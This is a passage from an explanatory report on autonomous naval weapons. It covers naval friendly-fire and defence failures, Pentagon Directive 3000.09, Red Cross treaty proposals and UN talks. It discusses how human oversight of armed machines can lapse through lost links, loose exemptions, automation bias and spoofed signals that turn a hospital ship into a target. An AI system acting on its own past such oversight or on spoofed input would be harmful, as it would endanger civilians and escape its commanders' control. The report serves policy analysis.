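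Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) raise a mathematical objection in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*. In their main example, an engineer suspected of sabotage supplies the software for a railway switch, and a robot must decide whether that software could ever send a train towards workers on the track. No program can answer this correctly for all possible software, because computer scientists have long known that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. Englert and colleagues admit that the example is artificial. The objection has little bearing on the governor, which compares a finite list of formulas with a finite list of facts and always reaches an answer. It matters more for anyone who hopes to check arbitrary software for hidden faults.

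In another of their examples, which is closer to what happens at sea, someone shoots a villain who is trying to switch a train towards the workers, not knowing that the switch has rusted in place and the workers were never in danger. A person could make this mistake as easily as a machine.

Another objection would remain even with better software. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) opens with a passage in which the philosopher Peter Asaro says that a legitimate decision to kill requires a trained, well-informed human who has time to deliberate and is accountable for the result. Devitt proposes that commanders deliberate in advance, much as patients leave instructions for medical care they may later be unable to discuss. The commanders would study the system in slowed-down simulations and then set out what it may do. This is more demanding than accepting a list of rules on a screen,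 but the drone could still encounter a situation they had not imagined.

Arkin replies to critics that a machine does not have to be perfect. In a passage that Briggs quotes, he is convinced that unmanned systems can perform "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Robots do not need to protect themselves, feel no fear or anger, and may eventually have better sensors. Judging machines against people is fair, since navies do not expect perfection from their sailors either. But Arkin's claim needs evidence from people and machines facing the same situations, and the simulated attacks made no such comparison. Mistakes may also be distributed differently, because a frightened gunner makes one bad decision, while a fault in shared software can affect every drone in a fleet on the same day.

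Arkin's strongest point is that a robot does not need to protect itself, whereas soldiers who kill civilians often say they feared for their own lives. But a person who controls a USV from a distant ship is not in danger from the boat on the screen either, so the governor loses most of this advantage when the link works and that operator is the fair comparison. If the link is down, the governor should be compared with holding fire.

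Arkin and colleagues suggest keeping the governor active when an operator has direct control of the weapon, so that it also checks human decisions. If a shot appeared to break a constraint, the operator would see a warning and have to pull the trigger a second time to fire. The decision would remain with a person, and the governor might catch a mistake, such as overlooking a hospital just outside the camera's view. The delay would be short, but if most of the warnings were false, operators would soon learn to ignore them and pull the trigger twice.

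## Automatic defences on crewed warships

Crewed warships have carried weapons that can fire without a new human decision since about 1980, so their record offers some evidence for comparing people with machines. Several official investigations describe ships that fired at the wrong target or failed to defend themselves. In these cases, people made most of the worst decisions.

### The Phalanx gun

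The Phalanx is a six-barrelled gun with its own radars and computer, built to destroy a missile that has got past a ship's other defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* gives its range as about one mile and its rate of fire as 3,000 rounds a minute. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that mile in about five seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to assess the target and approve the shot.

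When the search radar finds a contact, the computer checks whether it is getting closer, whether it could hit the ship and whether its speed is within set limits. If so, a second radar tracks it and the gun fires once it is in range. The second radar also follows the outgoing rounds, so the computer can keep correcting the aim. In outline, the rule is:

```text
may fire = the gun is in automatic mode
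       AND "hold fire" is off
       AND the target is in a permitted sector
       AND its range and speed are within limits
       AND it is closing on a course that could hit the ship
```

The crew controls the first two conditions and can set limits for others in advance. In manual mode, the computer prepares the shot and an operator presses the button to fire. In stand-by, the gun does not engage anything. "Hold fire" stops the gun from shooting but lets it keep tracking.

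A machine can apply these constraints because each depends on a switch or a radar measurement, but none of them establishes that the target is hostile. The gun does not use Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer was meant to shoot at a banner towed by a US Navy aircraft. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew targeted the aircraft instead, and the Phalanx shot it down. Both aviators survived.

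### Aegis

Aegis protects a much larger area. It links a powerful radar to computers and long-range missiles, and can track many contacts at once. Operators can write conditional rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine statements, based on a contact's range, speed, height, direction and IFF reply. Depending on the mode, the computer either prepares a shot and waits for a person to approve it, or fires by itself. In the most automatic mode, Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that matches the rules unless someone stops it.

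An active Auto-Special rule is an advance authorisation, like the approval in the pirate mission, but the people who activated it are aboard the ship, watching the same displays, and can switch it off in seconds. US policy on autonomous weapons makes an exception for some supervised defences on crewed ships.

### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The U.S. Navy (2018) has released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, with some passages blacked out.

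The crew had plenty of warning. The captain knew by about 8.15 pm that an Iraqi aircraft was heading south over the Gulf, and another US warship repeatedly reported that it was flying a "ship attack profile". The last few minutes went roughly like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.01 pm | Stark's radar picks up the fighter |
| 9.03 | At 43 nautical miles, a sailor asks to send a warning; the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
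| 9.05 | The fighter turns towards Stark, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 9.07 | The fighter launches its first missile |
| 9.08 | Stark sends its first warning; the fighter launches its second missile |
| 9.09 | Both missiles hit |

The ROE did not prevent the crew from firing. They made the captain responsible for protecting the ship from an imminent attack and stated that US forces did not intend "to absorb a first attack". But the officer in charge expected the fighter to fly past, and never treated its approach as a sign of hostile intent. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet. When another officer tried to take the weapons-control seat, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in it. The captain also thought the ship was at a higher state of alert than the officers on watch did.

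Stark never fired a weapon, and its Phalanx stayed in stand-by throughout. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the missiles came from about 30 degrees left of the bow and nobody turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire. The Phalanx also had an intermittent fault from a badly connected wire, and the crew had not fired it for eight weeks. Even so, Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

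### USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on Stark, the US military revised its ROE for the Gulf to emphasise that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after that attack, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), includes the Stark attack among the influences on the captain's decision.

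Aegis correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet and sending a civilian IFF code throughout. But the captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats, heard that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

The F-14 report began with a single military IFF reply. The operator's equipment accepted replies only from a selected distance, which did not update as the aircraft on the screen moved. For almost 90 seconds the operator left the setting near Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor then checked the flight schedule but missed Flight 655. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this mistake partly to the dark control room, a time zone difference and the flight's late departure.

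The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although their display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser had a similar display but did not check it. "I had no reason to doubt them", the adviser told investigators. Navy medical experts suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it.

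At least one officer aboard Vincennes suggested the contact might be an airliner, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. About 18 miles away, the captain of USS Sides saw the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat.

Vincennes sent nine warnings, but the investigation found that such warnings did not clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. The airliner's crew, busy with the climb, probably wasn't monitoring the civilian distress frequency. The captain took the silence as evidence of hostile intent.

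Fogarty concluded that the captain had applied the correct ROE, given the crew's reports. Those rules allowed force against an imminent attack, and the captain believed one was coming. But Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information.

The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist thought they might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were decisive, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been flying straight at the ship. The crew of Vincennes had labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy" soon after take-off, before anyone reported an F-14. If Crowe was right, this default was at least as dangerous as the altitude reports. Like the missing failure branches in the pirate mission, it allowed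 the process to continue towards an attack when a question had not been answered.

### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

An automatic gun probably selected the wrong target on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. Iraq had fired missiles towards the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. According to the Pentagon's account, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit Missouri. The account records no injuries.

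Some people question this explanation because the gun's computer should ignore anything that drifts as slowly as chaff. They suspect that an operator fired by accident, though there is no public evidence for this.

If the Pentagon's account is right, the crew decided to leave the gun in automatic mode, and nobody decided to fire that burst. The rule in force was the ship's standing permission to defend itself against missiles. Chaff accidentally did what the terrorists' false signal is meant to do in the hospital-ship scenario described by Brutzman and colleagues.

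A range limit would not have protected Missouri, because it applies to the target and not to rounds that miss. Blocking the sector around Missouri would have worked, but someone would have had to keep moving the blocked sector as the two ships changed position. The block would also have left a gap in Jarrett's defences towards the ship Iraq was trying to hit.

### USS Cole, 2000

On 12 October 2000, two men in a small boat packed with explosives came alongside the destroyer USS Cole while it refuelled in Aden, Yemen. The explosion killed 17 sailors and injured 39. The boat looked like harbour traffic, so radar would have shown nothing unusual, and nobody aboard judged it a threat.

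Crew members said the sentries on the USS Cole had no ammunition in their guns, according to The Washington Post's *Sentries on Cole could not have fired*. The sentries could not shoot without permission from the captain or another officer unless someone fired on them first. But a commission that reviewed the attack on the ship found the region's standing ROE adequate and saw no reason to revise them, according to DVIDS, a US military news service.

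Both accounts can be true, because the standing rules let a captain respond to hostile intent while the sentries' orders aboard the ship were stricter. Looser orders would still have helped only if a sentry had recognised the boat as hostile. A planner encoding a drone's orders could likewise turn a broad permission into a narrower one.

The Navy therefore investigated what the crew could have done before any question of shooting arose. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tragedy Update* (2001) reports that the investigation examined 62 protective measures and found that at least 11 might have prevented the attack or reduced the harm. One was identifying small craft as they approached. The Navy nevertheless concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on the information available, according to an announcement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

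### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornet jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. No one died or suffered major injuries, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025).

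Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at the ships that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for an anti-ship missile. The self-defence rule applied, as it had for Vincennes, but this time some of the equipment was at fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF and of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships.

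The people on watch did not know that IFF had failed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. Some of the crew also wrongly thought that every friendly aircraft had landed. Each mistake was a reason to think that an unidentified contact could not be one of their own.

This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Here the crew trusted the absence of an IFF reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile. If IFF identifies 99% of friendly jets, an unidentified contact has only about a 1% chance of being friendly. If a fault cuts that 99% to 30%, the chance rises to about 41%, but the screen looks the same.

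The crew of Vincennes made the opposite mistake, trusting one another over a correct display. Telling crews to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have helped one ship and hurt the other. A crew needs to know whether each system is working at that moment. A drone's orders could require a recent successful test of its IFF system, such as identifying a known friendly aircraft, before it treats a missing IFF reply as evidence that a contact is hostile.

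The investigation still held Gettysburg's captain responsible. It found the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available, and the Navy removed the captain from command. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and its crew had not taken part in planning that day's strikes.

The ceasefire order was also slow to come. After the first missile, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, but the officer supervising the watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. If someone must accept that there has been a mistake before ordering a stop, the order may come too late for the next target.

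### Would more automation have helped?

A machine fired without a fresh human decision in only one of the five incidents, and even that is disputed. It does not follow that automatic weapons are safer, since crews rarely let them choose when to fire. It is more useful to ask what an automatic defence would have done in each case:

| Ship | Main machine fault | Main human fault | Likely effect of an automatic defence |
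|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | An intermittent fault in the Phalanx | Assumed the fighter would fly past | Might have stopped a missile, given a clear field of fire |
| Vincennes | An IFF setting that did not follow the aircraft | Reported a climbing aircraft as descending | Depends on the rule |
| Jarrett | Probably mistook chaff for a missile | Left the gun in automatic mode near another ship | The defence was already automatic |
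| Cole | None known | Did not identify the boat as a threat | Little, because the boat resembled harbour traffic |
| Gettysburg | IFF and Link 16 failures | Fired without knowing about the failures | Could have fired at the same jets, perhaps sooner |

Automation would have helped most aboard Stark, where people were absent or not paying attention, and least where the sensors could not tell a threat from something harmless.

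In the Vincennes case, whether an automatic system would have fired depends on the exact rule it followed. A rule limited to fast contacts just above the waves would have excluded an airliner at 13,500 feet. But the captain had told headquarters that Vincennes would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and a computer following that rule would have done so. The captain waited until about 10 miles because the aircraft was not giving off the radar signals expected of an attacker. The delay gave the crew roughly another minute and a half to find the mistake, but they did not.

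### How long a person has

A skiff at 30 knots covers 2 kilometres in about 130 seconds. The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying a few metres above the sea from a warship's radar until the missile is roughly 25 kilometres away. At 850 metres per second, it covers that distance in about 29 seconds.

A person does not get all of that time. The defender has to hit the threat before it arrives, and needs time to aim and for the weapon to reach the target. With some plausible assumptions, the calculation looks like this:

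| | Skiff | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| First detected | 2 km away | 25 km away |
| Defender must hit it by | 500 m | 5 km |
| Time until it reaches that point | 97 s | 24 s |
| Tracking and aiming | 10 s | 5 s |
| Flight of the defender's weapon | 1 s | 6 s |
| **Left for a person** | **86 s** | **13 s** |

An alert officer might be able to veto a shot in 13 seconds, but could hardly examine the evidence for it. There would also be no time for a second shot if the first missed. Defence against fast missiles therefore has to rely on advance authorisation, with tight limits on the target's speed, height and direction, and on how long the authorisation lasts.

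Those limits will never separate every threat from every harmless contact. Flight 655 was travelling at 383 knots (about 197 metres per second), so a minimum speed of 250 metres per second would have excluded it and still included an Exocet. It would also have included a friendly fighter flying at high speed. Attack drones that fly at around 50 metres per second would fall below the limit, but they take more than eight minutes to travel 25 kilometres, so a person usually has time to decide whether to engage them.

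Firing on a single skiff can usually wait for approval too, since 86 seconds is enough for a warning and a look through a good camera. With a group of skiffs, there may not be time to assess each one. If an officer needs 30 seconds per boat, there is time for only two, and a US frigate counted thirteen Iranian gunboats on the morning of the Vincennes disaster. The commander could assess the group as a whole, or authorise fire in advance against any boat that starts shooting, but both options increase the risk to a fishing boat caught among the attackers.

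More time does not guarantee a better decision either. The captain of Vincennes had three to five minutes after learning of the aircraft, and the officers aboard Stark had longer. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the fact the decision depends on, such as whether an aircraft is climbing.

If a missile is heading for a USV with nobody aboard and no other ship nearby, waiting for approval risks only the vessel, so the case for an automatic reply is much weaker than it is on a crewed ship. But the USV also has to allow time for its commander to reply by radio. If the reply takes 60 seconds, the drone in this example must ask while the skiff is still about 1.6 kilometres away. If its camera cannot show weapons at that distance, the commander will have to decide without seeing whether the skiff is armed.

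## Limits on what a weapon may select

A commander who won't have time to examine each target can decide beforehand which kinds of target a weapon may select by itself, in what area and for how long. The Phalanx gun already has similar limits, since its computer ignores contacts outside a set range of speeds and courses. John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed a simple limit for all armed drones. The Pentagon has a longer written policy, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty. All three would let a machine shoot down a missile, but they disagree about whether it may attack a small boat with people in it.

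### Machines against machines

Canning worked at the Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia. In 2006 slides published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, Canning asked how an armed machine could tell a cruise ship from a warship, or "people who are just mad at you" from a determined enemy. Canning proposed to "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". A drone would automatically find and destroy the enemy's weapons, perhaps after using non-lethal means to persuade people to abandon them. It would have to ask a human before attacking people, according to The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007).

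The rule suits missiles, drones and uncrewed explosive boats. The machine still has to establish that a target has nobody aboard, but that is usually easier than working out what a crew intends.

A rule that a weapon may select objects but not people works much less well against a pirate skiff. If men in a skiff are firing rifles at a merchant ship, no naval gun can destroy a rifle and spare the person holding it. The outboard engine is a better target, but the helmsman usually sits beside it. If the drone's gun scatters its rounds by two metres at a range of one kilometre, aiming at the engine is much the same as aiming at the helmsman. At 200 metres the scatter shrinks to 40 centimetres, and a careful shot might spare everyone. The drone would then be well within rifle range, but a navy can accept losing a drone more easily than losing a crew.

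An officer could read Canning's rule in two ways. On a loose reading, the drone may fire at the rifles or the boat, and any deaths are a side effect. This permits almost everything the rule was meant to prevent. On a strict reading, the drone may not fire without permission if the shot is likely to hit someone. This protects the people in the skiff, but when the link is down, the drone can only fire at the engine from close range or hold its fire.

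Choosing the engine as the target also makes it hard to tell pirates from fishermen. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British campaign group Article 36, proposes building rules around the "target profile", roughly the pattern of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. A planner could check such a profile before launch, but a profile of a hot engine on a small, fast hull fits every fishing skiff in the area. To separate pirates from fishermen, the profile has to include what the people aboard are doing, which means the drone is again choosing among people.

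### The Pentagon's definitions

US policy is in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

| Term | Meaning in the directive | Example at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator | A drone that attacks any boat it classifies as hostile |
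| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The same, but designed so that operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | A Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | A drone that attacks three boats an officer picked from its photographs |
| Specific target group | A discrete group, such as one particular flotilla, and not a general class or type | "These three skiffs", but not "pirate skiffs" |

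Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the last definition the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

In the Naval Postgraduate School's pirate mission, a human approves the drone's classifications, but the attack instruction does not specify which boats to attack, so it is unclear which rules apply. Under the definition, the drone is semi-autonomous if it may attack only the boats the human approved, and autonomous if it may attack whatever boats it finds when the shooting starts.

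Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can also depend on a setting. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

### Judgement and control

Every weapon under the directive must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase requires an informed human decision before any use of force, but not a decision about each target. In one of his examples, a commander authorises force, an operator launches a missile, and the missile, which nobody can recall, finds its own target.

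The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, but officials still use it. In 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

Many campaigners, including Article 36, prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition either, but its supporters generally want a person to understand the target and circumstances of each attack. The US government rejects the phrase because, according to Horowitz, it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have.

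The two standards can lead to very different conclusions about the pirate drone, which may open fire more than eleven hours after its approval. A human gave that approval before the use of force, so it might satisfy the American standard if the commander understood how long it would last. But it would be hard to describe the approval as control over an attack on boats that arrived ten hours later.

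### Running out of time or contact

The directive sets limits on time and place but gives no numbers. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area.

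A drone with no radio link cannot receive operator input, so it must stop when it reaches a limit. Losing contact does not by itself require it to stop. It may continue while it is within its permitted time and area, so a lot depends on the people who set those limits. The directive also leaves "engagement" undefined. If the time limit starts with the first shot, it does not prevent a drone from acting on an outdated approval. A planner who wanted the approval to expire would have to write that into the order.

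The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from choosing targets that no authorised operator had selected if the craft lost contact. The 2023 version omits this rule, but its definitions lead to a similar result, because a drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and is no longer purely semi-autonomous. Designers now have to work this out from the definitions, however, and one of the new exemptions may apply instead.

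The directive also allows some risk of hitting the wrong target, since any weapon that fires carries that risk. Designers must reduce the probability and consequences of such failures to "acceptable levels" while still letting the weapon do its job. The directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

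They have to check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that testing includes realistic enemy tricks, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's software, mission, targets or surroundings requires a new review, so a drone approved for fighting warships in the open ocean would probably need another before it hunted pirates among fishing boats.

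Some defensive systems are exempt. The wording covers "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets" in these cases:

| What the weapon defends | Wording of the exemption | Must the attack be "time-critical or saturation"? |
|---|---|---|
| Bases with people in them | "Static defense of installations with personnel" | Yes |
| Crewed ships and other platforms | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" | Yes |
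| Uncrewed craft | "defending operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" | No |

The exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels, but only against materiel targets. The same paragraph exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming.

"Materiel" means equipment, not people, but Scharre's examples are aircraft and vehicles, which usually have people inside. The limit therefore seems to apply to what the weapon selects, not to who might die. If so, a supervised gun on a USV could fire by itself at a crewed skiff attacking the USV, and its design would not have needed senior review. Canning's rule, read strictly, would require an operator to approve the shot first.

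A gun on a crewed ship, where lives are at stake, qualifies only if it is intercepting an urgent or massed attack. The last row sets no such condition for a gun protecting an uncrewed boat, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The drafters may have reasoned that an uncrewed boat is easy to approach and capture, but the directive gives no explanation. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop armed robots that defend themselves.

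It is also unclear how this exemption works when the link fails. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its designers gave operators the ability to intervene, but an operator who has lost contact cannot do so. The natural reading is that the weapon is then no longer supervised and should stop choosing targets, but a navy under time pressure might argue that the weapon still qualifies because of its design. One sentence in the next version could specify which reading applies.

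An exempt weapon must still pass ordinary testing and legal review, and its operators must follow the law of war and their ROE. It does not need an additional review by officials outside its programme.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review that some weapons require if any one of four officials requests a waiver in a case of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 text no longer includes that wording, although another paragraph still requires a legal review of every weapon the services buy.

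Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) doubted that any weapon had ever been through senior review, and an official at a Pentagon briefing would not comment on individual systems. There is newer evidence about the Pentagon's related guidelines for "responsible AI". In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The directive requires monitoring for changes that would take a drone outside the conditions in which it was tested.

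### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That made the update due on 3 September. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the order called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

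No new version of the directive had surfaced by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version. The Pentagon may have missed its deadline, or it may have quietly replaced the directive. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later revealed the change. The revised doctrine refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If any new directive takes the same approach, its exemptions will be the first part to check.

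### The Red Cross proposal

The Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps people caught up in wars, set out its position in 2021. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. It would restrict the rest in several ways:

| Limit | What the Red Cross suggests | Effect on a naval drone |
|---|---|---|
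| Kind of target | For instance, only objects that are military by nature | Could select a warship or a missile, but not a skiff |
| Duration, area and scale | Tight enough for a person to judge the specific attack | An approval would expire, and would cover a small area |
| Situation | For instance, only where there are no civilians | No autonomous attacks in a port or a fishing ground |
| Supervision | A person can intervene and switch the weapon off in time | No autonomous attacks once the link fails |

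The words "by nature" allow a weapon to select a destroyer, which is a military object wherever it is, but not a skiff, an ordinary boat that becomes a target only because of what someone does with it. Recognising that use is the hardest task for a machine. A ban on targeting people would leave some doubt about whether a weapon may select crewed boats, as Canning's rule does, but the limit on objects largely removes that doubt.

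Of these limits, supervision would most reduce a drone's usefulness to a navy. A drone that has to stop choosing targets whenever it loses contact is of little use against an enemy who can jam radio links, and jamming is part of the reason navies want autonomous weapons.

### The talks in Geneva

States discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict mines and ban blinding lasers. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Decisions require consensus, so any state can block one.

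In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules. They agreed only after the US and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day removing parts of the draft, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of Washington Post reporting. The deleted text would have required systems to work "predictably" and "reliably". UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that the delegations also removed a requirement for a human to verify any target identified by AI before a strike. This requirement is similar to the human checkpoint in the pirate mission.

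The treaty's members met again from 16 to 21 November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed negotiating binding rules, which about 100 countries supported but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled.

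The members settled on two more years of work, in which the experts will draft an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call for negotiations.

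Most of the largest navies belong to countries that have resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* (2023), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, listed Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States as consistently resisting one. Some of them may have shifted since. China is harder to place because in 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Among other conditions, a weapon met its definition only if nobody could stop it once it had started, so a drone with a working recall signal would be allowed. Ukraine, although at war, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

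### The two scenarios under each rule

The pirate drone may lose contact after a human has approved its classifications. The swarm in port receives a false signal that makes a hospital ship look like an attacker.

| Rule | Pirates fire on the merchant ship | A false signal comes from the hospital ship |
|---|---|---|
| Canning, read strictly | May shoot at an engine if it can avoid the crew; otherwise must ask | Must ask, because the ship is full of people |
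| Canning, read loosely | May shoot at the weapons or the boat | May attack the source of the signal |
| Directive 3000.09 | May attack boats a human selected; needs senior review to choose others, unless an exemption applies | May attack without asking if the system passed its tests; probably exempt from senior review |
| Red Cross | May not choose a skiff or its crew | May not choose the ship, or fire autonomously in a busy port |

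The directive's treatment of the hospital ship is the most worrying. A swarm that guards crewed ships against sudden attack fits the exemption for "networked defense" well, as long as an operator can switch it off, so senior officials might never see the design. The main protection left is testing, which must involve "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a competent tester should try a false signal. The hospital ship's survival depends on the tester also thinking to place that signal on the ship.

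### Would new limits add anything?

The law already forbids attacks on hospital ships and fishing crews, but supporters of new limits argue that the existing rules depend on a person who can judge each attack. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, when or where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). In that case, nobody can judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A limit on the kind of target doesn't require that judgement, because a planner can apply it before launch.

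Such a limit also works better when the drone misidentifies a boat. In the earlier illustration, where one contact in 200 was hostile, about four out of five alarms were false. Arkin's governor would allow most of those shots because it relies on the same wrong label. A drone that may not select crewed boats would hold fire whenever it detected a crew, even if it had classified the boat as hostile. Detecting a crew can be difficult at night or in spray, but it is much easier than recognising a pirate.

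Horowitz makes a good case for leaving the law as it is. A weapon that could not be used lawfully would already fail its legal review. Software may identify an enemy warship more reliably than it could ever identify an individual fighter, and the open ocean is a relatively simple setting for doing so. A person still authorises the mission and is accountable for it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some US defence leaders think the country may have to develop these weapons if its rivals do. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because an inspector examining a drone cannot see whether a person approved its last shot.

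This case is strongest for a war between fleets, where a rule that stopped a ship from automatically shooting down missiles would get sailors killed for no benefit. It is much weaker for small boats near a coast, where the target looks like the other vessels around it. It also relies on a better safety record than the weapons have. Horowitz writes that navies have used Phalanx safely for decades, but a Phalanx probably hit USS Missouri in 1991, and a Japanese one shot down a US Navy aircraft in 1996. Legal review probably would not have prevented either accident, because the gun was lawful and the mistake was in how a crew used it.

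On balance, a rule that machines may not select crewed small boats as targets on their own seems worth having, and a navy could add it to its own ROE now, without a treaty. The rule could leave merchant crews undefended if they were attacked while a drone was out of contact, but much of that harm is avoidable. While the link still works, an officer can select three particular skiffs and authorise the drone to fire on them if they attack within the next half hour. The drone would have to keep those boats in view, and could then defend the merchant ship from them after the link failed. It could not fire on a fourth boat that arrived later, even if that was the only one shooting.

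## Uncrewed vessels attacked, seized and armed, 2016 to 2026

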